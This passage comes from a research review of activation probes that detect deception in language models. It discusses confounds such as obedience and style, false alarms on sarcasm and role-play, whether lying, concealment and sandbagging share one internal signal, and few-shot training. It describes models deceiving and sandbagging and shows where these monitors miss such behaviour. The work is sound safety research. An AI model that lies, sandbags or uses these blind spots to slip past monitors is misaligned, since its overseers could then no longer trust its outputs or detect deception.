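| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

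Scores this far below 0.5 in the last column suggest that the earlier probes used obedience as a sign of truth, which is reasonable when a model has learned to be honest. The forced-opposite questions separate obedience from truth. For example, the system prompt says to always answer "No" to a question whose right answer is "Yes", and the training data include both answers with their true labels.

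The perfect score against obedience is unsurprising, since the new training data target that shortcut. A probe might also have learned the reverse shortcut, that disobedient answers are true, which would help it under the persona's prompt, where the true answer goes against the role. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the true answer is the expected one, their main probe still scored 0.978, so it seems to depend much less on obedience in either direction.

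It has other weaknesses. On Gemma 3 27B, its average under the persona's prompt was 0.900, and for a Harry Potter wizard it was 0.693. A probe trained on a larger dataset, in which the model either repeats or contradicts information from its system prompt, averaged slightly higher there (0.934).

### False alarms on honest falsehoods

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give similar behaviour the opposite label. In their tests, a false statement counts as honest if nobody could reasonably take it as an attempt to deceive. They tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on facts under honest and dishonest instructions and the other on role-play.

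Both probes flagged 87–100% of the answers in each of four harmless settings, including sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor reciting a line. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model played an alien, or paraphrased or translated somebody else's lie. When the model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other probe flagged 4%.

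The recital, paraphrase and translation tests all use deceptive answers from the role-play dataset. A probe that detected only the content of a lie should have flagged all three often. A recited line has the same form as the training examples, in which a character answers a question in the first person, so the role-play probe may be responding to that form. The paraphrases also come with explanatory text, which dilutes an average over the whole answer.

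A false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, so these figures don't show whether the probes would still rank real lies above sarcasm. Gupta and colleagues didn't retrain the probes on honest sarcasm or recital, so their results don't show how more varied training data would affect the probes.

It isn't clear that the forced-opposite questions would help. They teach a probe to flag false answers whatever the reason for them, so it would presumably flag "wrong answers only" as well. That is a success by von Klinski and colleagues' definition but a false alarm by Gupta and colleagues', and more training data can't settle which answers a monitor should flag.

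### One signal or several kinds of deception

These failures have two competing explanations. A model might have one internal signal of deception that the probe misses because of confounds such as style and obedience, in which case better training data would produce a general detector. Alternatively, concealing a fact, bluffing and deliberately underperforming might have little in common inside the model. Each would then need its own probe.

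Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that there are several kinds of deception. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B by placing the same factual statement after an honest and a deceptive system prompt, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on the fact itself. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. They also wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

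| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen on that dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper limit because the probes were selected on the target data, but luck doesn't explain all of it. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated test data for each kind of deception, and the matching probe ranked in the top three of 16 in half of the cases, compared with about 19% by chance.

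These results don't rule out a single probe that covers every kind of deception. Each of these probes, including the best one, was trained on a single pair of prompts. A probe trained on many kinds of deception at once might do better, as it did in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Natarajan and colleagues also found signs of a shared signal. Six of their probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave highly correlated scores, and probes of many kinds did well on several of the generated datasets.

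Confounds explain Kumar's transfer results at least as well as the existence of several kinds of deception does. One test used MASK, a benchmark that records what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. In the largest Gemma 3 model, a probe trained on deceptive instructions scored 0.147 on MASK, and one trained on role-play scored 0.222. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception occupy separate regions of the activations. But unrelated directions would score near 0.5, and scores this low suggest a reversed sign instead. A confound that accompanies lies in one dataset and honest answers in the other would reverse the sign.

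The clearest evidence for a common signal is von Klinski and colleagues' finding that one change to the training data improved a single probe on all their main tests. But those tests all involve stating something false. A model that sandbags or leaves out a damaging fact may never state anything false, so a probe for falsehood could miss it. The greedy search's lists of components overlap about as much as chance predicts. This is weak evidence for several distinct signals, because different components may carry the same information.

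Both explanations may be partly right. Most false statements may share one signal, while other signals are specific to concealment or sandbagging. To measure the shared signal, a researcher could balance the known confounds within each kind of deception, train a probe on all kinds but one, and compare its performance on the held-out kind with that of a probe trained on that kind. This is leave-one-dataset-out testing with the data grouped by kind of deception.

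The answer matters in practice because running several probes raises the number of false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest answers and their errors are independent, at least one probe will flag $1-0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, of honest answers. Correlated errors would lower this figure.

### Learning from a handful of examples

Training on many kinds of deception requires examples of each, and real examples may be scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with either the same number of negatives or all available negatives. The tasks were detecting spam in the Enron email collection (1,750 negatives) and dishonesty in MASK (340 negatives).

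Extra negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best types of probe by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain shrank to 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on MASK.

A short calculation gives a sense of how much extra negatives can do. With $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives, the difference between a feature's class averages has a standard error, in standard deviations, of

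$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}}$$

With ten positives and ten negatives, this is 0.45. With ten positives and 1,750 negatives, it falls to 0.32, and adding more negatives would leave it at about 0.32. By this measure, adding any number of negatives to a balanced dataset helps no more than doubling both classes.

Ten positives are too few to pick out individual latents reliably. Among 16,384 independent noise features, the largest difference arising by chance is about four standard errors, or 1.3 standard deviations. That is larger than the difference of 1.14 for feature A, the informative feature in the earlier example, so a short list could easily consist mostly of noise. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave their SAE probes 1,024 latents, which makes the choice of any one latent less important.

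The advantage of extra negatives mostly disappeared when the dataset changed. On text-message spam, extra negatives raised the AUROC of probes trained on one to ten spam emails by only 0.012, and lowered the share of spam they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures were slightly worse than with balanced training. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the honesty probes only on MASK, so their study doesn't show whether a few examples of one kind of lie are enough to detect another.

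The spam scores may also be too high, because the researchers kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked directly. For deception, the results support keeping all the honest examples, but they don't show how many deceptive ones are needed. Yoo and Skapars had 172 deceptive answers from role-play, but their probe scored only 0.606 on sandbagging.

Synthetic examples can help a little. Doubling the number of positives with spam written by GPT-4o mini raised the AUROC of the five best probe types by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real examples did. Multiplying the positives by ten or twenty made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated text. Von Klinski and colleagues' forced-opposite questions are also synthetic, but they keep a probe from relying on a particular shortcut instead of imitating a few known cases. A researcher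 can write them without any real examples of a model lying.
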